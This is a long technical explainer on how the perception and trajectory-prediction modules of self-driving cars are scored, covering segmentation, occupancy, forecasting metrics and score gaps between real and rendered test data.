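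When a model predicts a small patch of a class that is absent from the image, mIoU hardly changes, but the patch counts as a whole false segment in PQ. Kirillov and colleagues compared two contest entries on ADE20k, a set of everyday scenes. Their mIoUs were similar, at 32.3 and 30.6, but their PQs for stuff were 27.4 and 19.3, because the weaker entry predicted many small patches of absent classes. Rendering faults that cause such patches would lower PQ more than mIoU.

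The same researchers measured how well annotators agree by treating one annotator's labels as the prediction and another's as the truth. On 30 Cityscapes images, the annotators reached a PQ of only 69.7. On Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street photographs, they reached 69.4 for the largest quarter of objects and 35.6 for the smallest quarter, mainly because they often failed to find the same small objects. A network's PQ on distant pedestrians therefore reflects the quality of the labels as much as the quality of the network.

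### Errors along the edge

IoU is less sensitive to outline errors on large objects than on small ones. If a prediction falls 2 pixels short on every side of a square object 100 pixels wide, the IoU is 96² / 100² = 0.92. The same 2-pixel error on a 20-pixel square gives 16² / 20² = 0.64. Doubling an object's width doubles the length of its outline but quadruples its area, so errors at the edge make up a smaller share of the total.

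Cheng and colleagues proposed scoring only the pixels near the edge. Let G be the labelled region and P the predicted one. From each, keep the pixels that lie inside the region and within d pixels of its outline, and call these bands G′ and P′. Then

boundary IoU = |G′ ∩ P′| / |G′ ∪ P′|

With d = 10, the two squares get nearly equal scores for equal errors at the edge. The 100-pixel square now scores 2,816 / 4,224 = 0.67, and the 20-pixel square still scores 0.64 because the band covers all of it.

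The width d has to allow for disagreement between annotators, which Cheng and colleagues found does not grow with object size. For Cityscapes they suggest 0.5% of the image diagonal, or about 11 pixels. They also tested the measure on Cityscapes by reducing correct object masks to 28 × 28 pixels and enlarging them again, which leaves large objects with blobby outlines. Average precision for large objects was still 91.4 when based on mask IoU, but 55.9 when edges were taken into account.

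Boundary IoU can miss errors in the interior of a mask. It gives a perfect score when comparing a solid disc with a ring d pixels thick that has the same outer edge, even though the ring is hollow. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend taking the lower of the ordinary and the boundary IoU.

### Road maps seen from above

Some networks turn camera images or lidar scans into a bird's-eye-view map of the surroundings. The map is a grid, and the network predicts which cells are drivable road, pedestrian crossing, lane divider and so on. Testers usually take the ground truth from a surveyed map and compute IoU over cells instead of pixels. *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for generated driving video, uses mIoU this way.

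Thin classes score poorly under this rule. If the network draws everything one cell too far to the left, a road 20 cells wide still has an IoU of 19/21 = 0.90, but a lane divider one cell wide has an IoU of zero. The mean of the two is 0.45, which suggests a poor map, although with half-metre cells everything is only 50 cm out of place.

Map classes can also overlap, since a crossing is part of the drivable road. A tester can score each class as a separate yes-or-no map, but then has to choose the confidence threshold at which a cell counts as "yes". If the tester picks the threshold that gives the best IoU on each test set, the score may not show a drop in confidence on synthetic images. The same is true of AP.

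### 3D occupancy and the thick wall

An occupancy network divides the space around the car into small cubes, called voxels, and predicts whether each is free or what kind of object fills it. It can therefore represent things that fit badly into boxes, such as an overhanging branch. The most common benchmark is Occ3D-nuScenes, which derives its labels from the nuScenes recordings. *CGOcc* (2026) describes its grid as reaching 40 m from the car in each horizontal direction, with 200 × 200 × 16 voxels with sides of 0.4 m. The mIoU is the mean over 17 classes of occupied voxels and leaves out free space. This makes sense because Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Fully Sparse 3D Occupancy Prediction* that more than 90% of voxels are empty, so a network that predicted every voxel to be free would be right about most of the grid.

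The labels come from lidar, which detects only surfaces. The review *Vision-based 3D occupancy prediction in autonomous driving* (2024) notes that a labelled car is often a hollow shell one voxel thick. To avoid treating unseen space as free, *Occ3D* (2023) traces rays from the sensors and scores only voxels that both the lidar and the cameras could observe. This excludes space behind the first surface on a camera's line of sight.

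Liu and colleagues showed how a network can benefit when the space behind a surface is not scored. If a wall is one voxel thick, the network can make a "thick" prediction that also fills all the space behind the wall's front surface, without being penalized.

| Predicted wall | Voxel IoU | Depth error under 1 m? |
|---|---|---|
| Thin, 0.4 m too near | 0 | yes |
| Thin, 0.4 m too far | 0 | yes |
| Thick, 0.4 m too near | 1/2 | yes |
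| Thick, 0.8 m too near | 1/3 | yes |
| Thick, 1.2 m too near | 1/4 | no |
| Thick, 0.4 m too far | 0 | yes |

A thin wall that is off by one voxel scores zero, while a thick wall that is off by three voxels still scores 1/4. An uncertain network scores best by placing surfaces too close and filling in everything behind them.

Their alternative, RayIoU, casts lidar-like rays and finds the first occupied voxel that each ray meets in the prediction and in the ground truth. The ray is a true positive if the classes agree and the two distances differ by less than a limit. Otherwise it counts as a false negative for the true class and a false positive for the predicted class. The formula is again TP / (TP + FP + FN), averaged over classes and then over limits of 1, 2 and 4 m. Predicting thicker surfaces no longer raises the score, as the last column of the table shows for the 1 m limit. The rays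 start from eight positions along the car's path, so they reach some surfaces that are hidden at the moment of the prediction.

mIoU and RayIoU can rank the same networks differently. Developers can train a network on visible voxels only, which leaves it free to fill the space behind surfaces. This raised BEVFormer's mIoU from 23.7 to 39.2 but lowered its RayIoU by about a point. It raised FB-Occ's mIoU from 27.9 to 39.1 and lowered its RayIoU from 35.6 to 33.5. Liu and colleagues also report that their own network, SparseOcc, beats FB-Occ on RayIoU by 35.1 to 33.5 despite a much lower mIoU. However, that comparison uses the FB-Occ trained on visible voxels only. The version trained without that restriction scored 35.6, slightly higher than SparseOcc.

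*PanoBench* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with both real and rendered scenes, reports a similar split. On its labels for the KITTI-360 recordings, the network GaussianFormer had about twice the occupancy IoU of SparseOcc, but SparseOcc had the higher RayIoU at every distance limit. GaussianFormer fills in the hidden parts of objects, which raises its IoU, but it also tends to predict occupied voxels in front of the true surface, and one such voxel in a ray's path is enough to make that ray count as an error.

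RayIoU also misses some errors. It leaves out rays that meet nothing in the ground truth, so it doesn't penalize a phantom object along a line of sight that should be clear. At the 4 m limit, it also counts a pedestrian predicted 3.5 m from the correct place as correct, much as the loosest nuScenes rule does for boxes.

### Pixels and voxels that do not count

Benchmarks built from real recordings usually exclude regions where the correct label is unclear from scoring, but synthetic labels rarely have such regions. Cityscapes annotators mark these pixels "void". About 3% of pixels in the finely labelled images have no class, which in a one-million-pixel image is 30,000 pixels, or the area of thirty pedestrians from the first example. A renderer labels every pixel, including distant tangles of poles and bicycles that an annotator would have skipped, so the synthetic test is harder unless the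 tester creates an equivalent void region.

PQ needs extra rules for such regions. Kirillov and colleagues remove void pixels from a predicted segment before matching it, and they don't count an unmatched segment as an error if more than half of it lies in a void region. They do the same where annotators have drawn a crowd as a single group. A simulator gives every person in the crowd a separate ID, so a network that would not be penalized on a real image is marked as missing individual people on the rendered one.

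Human outlines are also imprecise. When two annotators labelled the same 30 Cityscapes images, they agreed on 96% of pixels, or 98% after leaving out those that either had marked void. Even small differences matter for small objects. If one annotator draws a pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 high and another draws the outline 2 pixels further in on every side, their IoU is 36 × 96 / 4,000 = 0.86. *KITTI-360* (2021), whose image labels are partly inferred by computer, handles doubtful pixels by weighting each one by the confidence in its label.

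Rendered masks have no such noise, which should raise scores. But a network trained on hand-drawn outlines may have learned the annotators' habits, such as drawing outlines slightly too large, and would then lose points against an exact mask. An edited recording avoids this mismatch because it keeps the original labels, including their void regions and errors.

Occupancy labels for the same scene can differ greatly depending on how they are built. Feng and colleagues built labels from simulated lidar, in the style of Occ3D, for a town in the CARLA simulator, where the complete shape of every object is known. Scored against the complete shapes, these labels reached an mIoU of 32.6 overall and 5.9 for vehicles. A network that reproduced the lidar-style labels perfectly would therefore score poorly on the simulator's own labels. Their version of the Occ3D method was an approximation that used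 a single lidar sweep for moving objects, which probably explains part of the vehicle result. Even so, testers comparing occupancy scores on real and rendered data should build both sets of labels in the same way, which a simulator with a virtual lidar makes possible.

The scored region can also differ. Feng and colleagues score a whole car or person once any part of it has been visible in a short window of frames, while *Occ3D* scores only what is visible at the current moment. *Easy3D-Labels* (2025) reports only RayIoU on a dataset without a camera mask, because mIoU would be unfair there to networks trained without 3D labels.

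Finally, the tester has to decide how to handle a class that is absent from both the test set and the predictions, since its IoU is 0/0. *CGOcc* counts it as zero, while Feng and colleagues leave it out. If a simulated town has no trailers, the model predicts none, and the other 16 classes average 50, counting trailers as zero gives an mIoU of 47.1 and leaving them out gives 50.

### Recent scores

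On Cityscapes, the best mIoU rose from 67.1 in 2016 to 80.6 by early 2018, though the later figure comes from the validation images. Newer networks score higher. Newer datasets such as *SydneyScapes* (2025), which shows Australian streets, keep the 19 Cityscapes classes so that results remain comparable.

Occupancy scores are much lower. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SelectOccFlow*, compared camera-based networks on Occ3D-nuScenes in October 2026.

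| Network | mIoU | RayIoU |
|---|---|---|
| ALOcc | 45.5 | 43.7 |
| SelectOccFlow | 44.6 | 43.3 |
| STCOcc | 42.2 | 41.7 |
| FB-Occ | 39.8 | 39.0 |

The networks rank in the same order in both columns, but the mIoU scores come from versions trained only on visible voxels, while the RayIoU scores come from versions trained without that restriction. No single version of ALOcc has been shown to reach both 45.5 mIoU and 43.7 RayIoU.

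The averages also hide large differences between classes. ALOcc has an IoU of 84.9 on drivable surface, 55.9 on cars and 32.4 on pedestrians. *LetOccVote* (2026) notes that some researchers leave out two vaguely defined classes, "others" and "other flat". Doing so would raise ALOcc's average from 45.5 to 47.3, a gain of twice its lead over SelectOccFlow. Scores also depend on model size and sensors. *FMOcc* (2025) gained 4.5 points of mIoU from a larger image-processing network, and *AdaOcc* (2026) reached a RayIoU of 50.9 by adding lidar to the cameras.

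Wang and colleagues also tested the networks on nuScenes-C, a set of recordings edited to add artificial snow, fog, darkness and other disturbances. ALOcc's mIoU fell to 35.3 in fog and 10.1 in snow. SelectOccFlow, which scores lower than ALOcc on the clear images, scored 12.4 in snow and averaged 28.0 to ALOcc's 27.7. The labels were the same throughout, so the change in ranking comes from the images, but recordings of real snow would be needed to tell whether it also occurs on the road.

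## How is the error of a trajectory predictor measured?

The basic measure for trajectory predictors is displacement error, the straight-line distance in metres between a road user's forecast position and its actual position at the same moment. A forecast covers several seconds, whereas detection and segmentation tests compare a module's output with the scene at a single moment.

### Average and final displacement error

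If d₁, d₂, ..., d_T are the displacement errors at T future moments, then

- average displacement error: ADE = (d₁ + d₂ + ... + d_T) / T
- final displacement error: FDE = d_T

Suppose a predictor forecasts two paths for a car, and the tester checks each at three moments. The first path is off by 1, 2 and 3 m, so its ADE is 2 m and its FDE is 3 m. The second is off by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 m, so its ADE is 0.5 m and its FDE is 0.8 m.

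Errors tend to grow with time, so a score is hard to interpret without the forecast horizon. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) reports results for a simple model that assumes every road user keeps its current velocity. Its FDE was 17.44 m after six seconds, compared with 7.89 m after three seconds on the older Argoverse 1. The newer dataset also contains more unusual movements, which probably explains part of the increase.

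### One recorded future, several possible ones

A car approaching a junction may turn left or go straight on, and its earlier movements may fit both. The recording shows only what the driver did that time, and nobody can replay the situation to see how often it would end differently. If the car went straight on, a forecast left turn counts as a large error, even if the driver was just as likely to turn.

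A predictor that outputs only one path can therefore do well by splitting the difference. Suppose the two possible end positions are 20 m apart and equally likely. A forecast of either one has an error of zero half the time and 20 m otherwise, an average of 10 m. A forecast halfway between them is always 10 m out, so it scores the same, although no driver would go there. (Training on squared errors favours the halfway forecast outright, since 10² is less than the average of 0 and 20².)

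If the car's speed is also uncertain, the forecast between the two roads can also have the lowest displacement error. Suppose the car is equally likely to end up 10 or 20 m past the centre of the junction, on either road. The forecast with the lowest average FDE is a point on the street corner, 6.7 m from the centre line of each road, with an average error of 11.2 m. The best forecast on either road has an average error of 11.6 m.

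Most predictors avoid this problem by producing several paths, each with a probability. The tester then scores only the best of k paths:

- minADE_k = the smallest ADE among the k paths
- minFDE_k = the smallest FDE among the k paths

If the predictor outputs more than k paths, the tester keeps the k most probable (Yao, 2026, *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*). For the two paths in the first example, minADE is 0.5 m and minFDE is 0.8 m. Testers take the minimum to avoid penalising plausible futures that did not happen (*Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving based on Multi-Head Attention*, 2020).

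The minimum does not penalise implausible futures either. If a predictor gives a very high probability to a car going straight on, it can lower its expected minFDE by forecasting that path once instead of six times and using the other five paths for turns and sudden stops, however unlikely they are. On Argoverse 2, BANet, the predictor that won the 2022 contest, had a minFDE of 4.61 m with one path and 1.36 m with six. Part of that improvement comes from predicting real alternatives and part from having more attempts, and minFDE does not separate the two.

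### Adding a penalty for low probability

The minimum also ignores the probabilities. In the example, minADE is 0.5 m even if the predictor gave the second path a probability of only 5%, though a planner that relied on the probabilities would prepare mainly for the first path. Argoverse 2 therefore ranks predictors by a score that adds a penalty:

brier-minFDE = minFDE + (1 − p)²

Here p is the probability of the path with the smallest final error. With p = 0.05, the score is 0.8 + 0.95² = 1.70. With p = 0.95, it would be 0.80.

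The penalty has no unit, but it is added to a distance in metres. Its maximum is 1, which is large compared with the errors of the best predictors. In the leaderboard scores that Wilson and colleagues copied in December 2022, GANet had the lowest minFDE, 1.34 m, but BANet ranked first, with a brier-minFDE of 1.92 to GANet's 1.96. BANet's average penalty was 0.56, the same as if it had always given the best path a probability of about 25%. Equal probabilities for six paths would give a penalty of 0.69.

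Reporting the true probabilities does not always give a predictor the lowest average penalty. If a car has three possible paths with true probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, and the predictor forecasts all three equally well, it gets the lowest average penalty by reporting 60%, 20% and 20%. With only two possible paths, it does so by reporting the true probabilities.

### Misses and the rules of three benchmarks

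The miss rate is the share of cases in which none of the k paths comes close enough to the recorded one. Each benchmark has its own definition of "close enough", as well as its own horizon and ranking score.

| | Argoverse 2 | Waymo | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past movement supplied | 5 s | 1 s | 2 s |
| Forecast horizon | 6 s | 8 s, with scores at 3, 5 and 8 s | 6 s |
| Paths scored (k) | 1 and 6 | up to 6 | usually 5 and 10 |
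| A path is a hit if it | ends within 2 m | meets limits that vary with time and speed | stays within 2 m throughout |
| Ranking score | brier-minFDE | soft mAP | minADE with k = 5 |

*Context-Aware Scene Prediction Network (CASPNet)* (2022) reports the nuScenes ranking rule. Papers that use nuScenes, such as *GC-GAT* (2025), compare the largest error along each path with the 2 m limit. A forecast that cuts a corner by 3 m and ends 1 m from the true endpoint would therefore be a miss on nuScenes but a hit on Argoverse 2, which checks only the endpoint.

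Waymo's rules page *Interaction Prediction* sets separate limits for sideways and lengthways error. For road users that start at more than 11 m/s, the limits are 1 m sideways and 2 m lengthways at three seconds, 1.8 and 3.6 m at five seconds, and 3 and 6 m at eight seconds. They are half as large for starting speeds below 1.4 m/s and increase linearly with speed in between. A forecast that is 5 m too far ahead after eight seconds can therefore count as a hit for a fast car but not for a slowly walking pedestrian, whose limits are 1.5 m sideways and 3 m lengthways. Since only the initial speed matters, a car waiting at a red light is judged by the halved limits even if the light changes and it drives off.

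### Why straight driving dominates the mean

Displacement errors and miss rates are averages over all test cases, and most driving is uneventful. Suppose 95 of the 100 cars in a test go straight and five turn. Predictor A has an ADE of 0.5 m for the cars going straight and 4 m for those turning, while predictor B has 0.3 m and 7 m. B has the lower overall ADE (0.635 m versus 0.675 m), although it is much worse at predicting turns.

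Wilson and colleagues responded by selecting harder cases for Argoverse 2. They scored each track in their driving logs on the type of road user, its motion, the complexity of the map, the surrounding traffic and its relation to the recording car, and favoured tracks with high scores. On Argoverse 1, the constant-velocity model had a lower error (7.89 m) than a method that looks up similar past tracks and uses the map (8.12 m). On Argoverse 2, the constant-velocity model had the higher error, 17.44 m against 15.51 m. Harder cases make the benchmark better at exposing weak predictors, but the measured errors are higher than those to expect in ordinary traffic. In simulated traffic, the tester or the traffic model determines the mix of easy and hard cases.

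Another remedy is to report scores for separate subsets. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) describes tests that divide the data by type of path, place or danger.

### Average precision for paths

Waymo's main score includes such a division. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which introduced Waymo's motion dataset, adapted mean average precision from object detection to forecasts. According to Waymo's *Motion Prediction*, the tester first sorts the recorded paths into eight groups by shape: stationary, straight, straight-left, straight-right, left turn, right turn, and U-turns in either direction.

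Within each group, the tester pools all the forecast paths and ranks them by confidence. For each road user, the most confident path that meets the limits described above is a true positive, and all the others are false positives. The tester then computes average precision from the precision-recall curve, as for boxes, and takes the mean over the groups, so a group of rare U-turns counts as much as all the straight driving.

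Suppose a group contains two cars, each with two forecast paths. The first car's paths have confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and both meet the limits. The second car's paths have confidences of 0.7 and 0.1, and only the first meets them. Ranked by confidence, the four paths are a hit, a false positive, a hit and a false positive, so AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.83. The first false positive meets the limits but duplicates an earlier hit. Soft mAP ignores such duplicates, which raises the AP to 1. Waymo ranks predictors by soft mAP, averaged over the types of road user and the three evaluation times.

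Unlike minADE, mAP penalizes a predictor for ranking wrong paths above the right one. In one of Waymo's examples, four forecasts have confidences of 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Only the second is right, so the AP is 0.5, whereas it would be 1 if the right forecast had ranked first. Like AP for boxes, mAP does not measure calibration. It also treats all hits alike, whether the forecast is 10 cm or 2 m from the recorded position.

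### Scoring road users together

The metrics described so far use the best path for each road user separately, which can hide forecasts that make no sense together. Suppose cars A and B reach a junction at the same time, and in the recording A goes first while B waits. A predictor outputs two possible futures, one in which both cars go and one in which both wait. The first contains the right path for A and the second contains the right path for B, so minADE is zero for both cars. Yet neither future matches the recording, and in the first the cars collide.

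Joint metrics require the tester to choose one future for everyone. For M road users,

joint minADE = min over futures i of [ (1/M) × Σ ADE of road user j in future i ]

Yao calls this minSADE, where S stands for "scene". If confusing "go" with "wait" produces an ADE of 10 m, each future in the example has one error of zero and one of 10 m, which average 5 m, so the joint minADE is 5 m. The joint minFDE is calculated the same way from final displacement errors.

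Joint scores are harder to lower than scores that use the best path for each road user separately. With six paths for each of ten road users, choosing separately is equivalent to picking the best of about 60 million combinations, while a joint metric allows only six. In Waymo's interaction contest, predictors forecast up to six joint futures for two interacting road users, and a future counts as a hit only if both of its paths meet the limits. Argoverse's *Motion Forecasting* describes a similar division between a contest that scores one "focal" road user per scene and a multi-agent contest that scores several. Wilson and colleagues define the road users scored in the multi-agent contest as those within 30 m of the recording car that its sensors tracked throughout the scene.

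### Errors along and across the path

Displacement error does not distinguish a forecast that has the car arriving late from one that puts it in the wrong lane. *Physically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (Girase, Hoang et al., 2021) separates the two by projecting the forecast onto the path the car actually drove. At each moment, the along-track error is how far the forecast is ahead of or behind the car along that path, and the cross-track error is how far the forecast is to the side of the path.

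For a car at 10 m/s, a 3 m along-track error means the forecast has the car arriving 0.3 seconds early or late, while a 3 m cross-track error can place it in the next lane. Which error is worse depends on how the planner uses the forecast.

Girase and colleagues measured both errors for the most probable path on nuScenes.

| Predictor | Displacement (m) | Along-track (m) | Cross-track (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
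| PTNet | 2.04 | 1.82 | 0.51 |
| GoalNet | 2.05 | 1.84 | 0.48 |
| MTP | 2.77 | 2.44 | 0.77 |
| MultiPath | 4.01 | 3.62 | 0.90 |
| CoverNet | 4.57 | 4.07 | 1.14 |

All five had along-track errors more than three times as large as their cross-track errors, so on average they predicted speed less accurately than route. These averages include many cars whose route was obvious, and cross-track errors at junctions may be much larger.

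Waymo's lengthways and sideways errors are similar to along-track and cross-track errors, but their axes follow the car's heading at the moment of scoring. A forecast that follows the right path round a bend too slowly therefore has zero cross-track error, but its sideways error under Waymo's rules can be several metres.

### Impossible paths and collisions

A forecast can have a low displacement error and still describe a movement that no car could make. PTNet and GoalNet have almost the same displacement error, but Girase and colleagues found that about 65% of GoalNet's paths contained a turn tighter than a car can make. None of PTNet's paths did, because PTNet generates them with a model of how cars steer. Some of GoalNet's violations may come from cars that had almost stopped, where even a slight change of heading counts as a very tight turn. Sideways acceleration was also impossibly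 high in 17% of GoalNet's paths and 9% of PTNet's.

The off-road rate measures how often forecasts leave the drivable area. It is useful alongside minADE because it covers every predicted path, not just the one with the lowest error. Papers define it differently. *CASPNet* counts every path that is not entirely on the road, while *Trajectory Forecasts in Unknown Environments Conditioned on Grid-Based Plans* (2020) counts individual points off the road. If one of five paths leaves the road for the last three of its twelve points, the rate is 20% under the first definition and 5% under the second. Neither definition detects a predicted path into oncoming traffic, since the oncoming lane is also drivable. The 2020 paper therefore adds an "off-yaw" measure, which checks the direction of travel.

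Hagenus and colleagues define the collision rate as the share of cases in which a forecast path hits a neighbouring road user at least once. Waymo's version, the overlap rate, uses only the most confident forecast. In the single-agent contest, that forecast is compared with the recorded movements of other road users, who were responding to what really happened. If a car is wrongly forecast to pull out, the test may count a collision that the other driver would have avoided by braking.

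### Labelled tracks and detector tracks

All these scores also depend on the quality of the past tracks that the predictor receives. According to its paper, Waymo's dataset uses high-quality tracks so that researchers can study behaviour without dealing with perception errors. The nuScenes tracks come from human annotators. Argoverse 2's tracks are less clean, and Wilson and colleagues describe the errors in them as typical of the best 3D trackers of the time.

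A predictor in a car works from the output of its detector and tracker, and small position errors in that output can cause large forecast errors. Suppose a detector places a car 0.3 m too far back in one frame and 0.3 m too far forward in the next, half a second later. The car then appears to be moving 1.2 m/s faster than it is. If the predictor extends that motion for six seconds, its forecast ends more than 7 m too far ahead. A longer history helps the predictor smooth out such errors.

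Hagenus and colleagues review tests that imitate these faults by deleting past positions, keeping only the latest one, or adding random noise to positions and headings. These tests show which kinds of fault a predictor can tolerate. Real detector errors can be harder to handle because they often persist from frame to frame, as when a detector places a partly hidden car too close to the camera for several seconds.

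Detector tracks can also make a predictor look more accurate than it is. Suppose a predictor has an ADE of 0.5 m for eight nearby pedestrians and 3 m for two distant ones, for an average of 1 m. If the detector misses the two distant pedestrians and the tester scores only the detected pedestrians, ADE falls to 0.5 m. A tester who uses detector tracks needs to report how many road users are missing from the average.

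In a separate Argoverse task, the program receives raw sensor data instead of finished tracks and must detect, track and forecast objects of 26 classes. This task forecasts only three seconds ahead, so comparing its scores with those of the six-second contest would not show the effect of detector errors. To measure that effect, the same predictor has to be run on the same scenes, once with finished tracks and once with tracks built from a detector's output.

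Yao points out that the ground-truth positions are measurements and may contain noise, so even a perfect forecast of the true motion could have a small displacement error.

### Leading scores

The scores below come from Wizwand, a website that compiles benchmark results. The minFDE and mAP scores are from its *Motion Prediction*, the single-agent miss rate and the nuScenes score are from its *Motion forecasting*, and the joint score is from its *Multi-agent Motion Forecasting on Argoverse 2 (test)*. The site's lists are incomplete and sometimes disagree, so the official leaderboards may contain better results.

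| Benchmark | Measure | Best listed score | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2, one road user | minFDE, k = 6 | 1.15 m | SEPT |
| Argoverse 2, one road user | miss rate, k = 6 | 12% | DeMo |
| Argoverse 2, several road users | average minFDE, k = 6 | 1.24 m | DeMo |
| Waymo | mAP | 46.65 | ModeSeq |
| nuScenes | minADE, k = 5 | 1.19 m | LAformer |

In December 2022, the best single-agent scores Wilson and colleagues reported for Argoverse 2 were a minFDE of 1.34 m and a miss rate of 17%. Progress on nuScenes is harder to follow because prediction is not in Fong and colleagues' 2025 list of the challenges on its website.

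A predictor with a minFDE near 1 m can have a much larger error in its main forecast. DeMo's average error on the multi-agent Argoverse 2 test rises from 1.24 m to 2.78 m when the model is limited to one joint future. The leading single-agent predictors of 2022 had errors of 4.5 to 5 m when limited to one path, probably in part because the single-agent contest scores the road user whose movement the organisers judged most interesting in each scene.

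## How do scores change on computer-rendered scenes, and why?

A detector trained on real streets may score lower on rendered ones because they look different from its training images. Its score can also change because the rendered set has different labels, more or fewer objects, or a different mix of easy and hard cases. Comparing unrelated real and rendered images cannot separate these causes.

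### One detector, two unrelated datasets

Ljungqvist, Nordander and colleagues (2023), in *Object Detector Differences when using Synthetic and Real Training Data*, trained one version of the detector YOLOv3 on real street images from Berkeley Deep Drive (BDD, or BDD100K) and another on images from the game *Grand Theft Auto V* (GTA V). They tested both versions on new images from each source. The scores are mAP over five classes at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

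| Detector trained on | mAP on real BDD | mAP on rendered GTA V |
|---|---|---|
| GTA V | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| BDD | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The researchers trained each version twice from different random starting points, and the scores changed by less than 0.01.

The detector trained on GTA V images scores much lower on real streets, so training on such images is risky. The second row is the relevant one for testing, because the module under test has usually been trained on real data. In that row, the BDD detector scores almost the same on both test sets.

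The equal averages do not show that GTA V is a good substitute for real streets. No GTA V image corresponds to a real one, so nobody can check whether the detector succeeds and fails on the same things in both sets. The averages could also be equal because scores rose for some classes and fell for others.

The two sets also differ in difficulty. The GTA V detector scored 0.89 on GTA V images, about twice what the BDD detector scored on BDD, so the game's scenes may be easier for a detector trained on them. Neighbouring frames of the same game video may have ended up in both the training and the test data, which would inflate the 0.89. However, GTA V objects are smaller on average, about 30 pixels wide compared with 39 in BDD when images are scaled to YOLOv3's input width of 416 pixels. The BDD detector's equal scores on the two sets could mean that easier scenes made up for unfamiliar graphics.

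Scores change differently on other rendered sets. *Synscapes* (2018), which introduced a photorealistic set of street scenes, reports that publicly available networks trained on real data scored consistently lower on synthetic sets than on the real sets they were trained on. Nowruzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2019) tested a smaller detector on three real and three rendered sets in *How much real data do we actually need*. The versions trained on real data scored much better on Synscapes than on images from GTA V or CARLA.

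*Synscapes* points out that when a network misses a rendered pedestrian, it is hard to tell whether the miss indicates a real fault in the network. Kolbe (2025), in *Mind the Domain Gap*, makes a related objection to comparing a simulated scene with a different real one, because the result combines the effects of the network's own weaknesses, differences in class definitions and differences in how the data represent objects. Kolbe's solution is to simulate the location that the real sensors recorded.

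### Cloning a real drive

The best-known early experiment of this kind is Virtual KITTI. In *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis*, Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016) rebuilt five KITTI videos in the game engine Unity. They took the positions of the cars and the camera from the recordings, placed trees, buildings and side roads by hand, and adjusted the sun until the shadows looked right. Each virtual world took one person about a day to make.

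They then ran a car detector trained on real images, paired with one of two trackers (DP-MCF or MDP), on the real videos and on the clones. Their main score was multi-object tracking accuracy (MOTA), which is 100% minus misses, false positives and mix-ups between cars, each as a share of all labelled cars.

| Tracker and videos | MOTA | Average IoU of matches | Cars tracked at least 80% of the time | Precision | Recall |
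|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-MCF, real | 81.7 | 85.7 | 73.9 | 96.2 | 88.1 |
| DP-MCF, clones | 82.2 | 78.9 | 63.9 | 98.2 | 86.7 |
| MDP, real | 85.9 | 84.8 | 65.2 | 96.7 | 90.3 |
| MDP, clones | 86.0 | 80.5 | 60.3 | 99.1 | 87.9 |

All figures are percentages. MOTA differs by half a point or less, and the researchers concluded that the gap between the real and virtual worlds was small. The other columns show larger differences. DP-MCF followed 74% of the real cars for most of their time in view, but only 64% of the virtual ones. In the busiest urban video, its MOTA was almost the same on the clone (73.1 against 73.9) because a rise in precision from 93.1 to 98.4 nearly offset a fall in recall from 85.5 to 79.5.

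Gaidon and colleagues attribute most of these differences to KITTI's annotators, who labeled heavily hidden or cut-off cars inconsistently. They may be right, but then the clones did not reproduce KITTI's test for trackers.

The method also favoured a small gap. For each pair of videos, the researchers searched for tracker settings that gave a high MOTA on both and a small difference between the two. A team testing a finished product cannot retune it for every clip and should expect larger differences than those in the MOTA column.

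Segmentation tests can use the same design. *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing* (2021) uses pairs of equivalent real and synthetic scenes to test whether the synthetic ones reveal exactly the same failures as the real ones, which is a stricter requirement than equal average scores.

### Digital twins and simulated lidar

A virtual copy of a recorded place and its traffic is often called a digital twin. In *Analyzing synthetic datasets through the training and inference domain gap*, Rajendran, Tang and van Paasschen (2023) built one for nuScenes and used it to separate the training gap from the inference gap. The training gap concerns how useful synthetic data are for teaching a detector. The inference gap concerns whether testing on synthetic data is representative of real-world testing. It therefore corresponds to the real-to-sim gap, which is the change in score when a module trained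 on real data is tested on synthetic counterparts of the real test data.

The researchers adjusted their generator to reduce both gaps, and report an improvement of more than 18% on bicycles, a rare class. That result concerns training, and anyone using a generator adjusted to suit one detector for testing would have to check it with another, for the same reason that we can infer little about untuned trackers from Virtual KITTI's tuned ones.

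Some datasets now include a digital twin, a virtual copy of the area where the data was recorded. *DrivIng* (2026) provides one for its entire route of about 18 km through city, suburb and motorway, but its published benchmark scores come from the real recordings.

Researchers can use lidar twins to find out which faults in a simulation affect scores. A simple lidar simulator sends out each laser pulse as a straight ray and places a point on the first surface it meets. Some real pulses never return, because the surface is dark or the pulse strikes it at a shallow angle. Others pass partly through leaves or glass and return two echoes. Manivasagam and colleagues recreated twenty 20-second drives on a Californian highway and compared a detector's AP on the real and simulated scans, at an IoU threshold of 0.7. With their basic simulator, the two APs differed by about 0.05.

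The researchers then changed one feature of the simulation at a time, and motion had the largest effect. A spinning lidar takes about a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings. A car at 30 m/s travels 3 m in that time, so its points appear stretched or squashed. When the simulator froze all other vehicles during each scan, as many simulators do, the AP difference rose to 0.20. The effect should be smaller on a residential street, where a car at 50 km/h moves only 1.4 m per scan.

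Vehicle shape mattered less. The basic simulator used shapes built from recorded lidar points, and replacing them with vehicle models from a commercial library increased the difference to 0.08.

Each simulated scan had a real counterpart, which the researchers also used to correct the simulation. They deleted simulated points where no real pulse had returned and moved others to their measured distance, which cut the AP difference to 0.01. These corrections are impossible for a scene that never happened, but the result shows how much the difference might shrink with better models of materials and shapes.

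A smaller AP difference did not always mean a more faithful simulation. In one variant, detection agreement, which compares the detector's outputs scan by scan, improved even though the AP difference grew slightly, from 0.047 to 0.056.

### Boxes drawn by different rules

Even a perfect sensor simulation would not produce equal scores if the real and synthetic labels followed different rules. An annotator labeling a car in a real lidar scan usually has points on only one or two of its sides and has to estimate where the rest of it ends. A simulator reads the car's dimensions from the 3D model.

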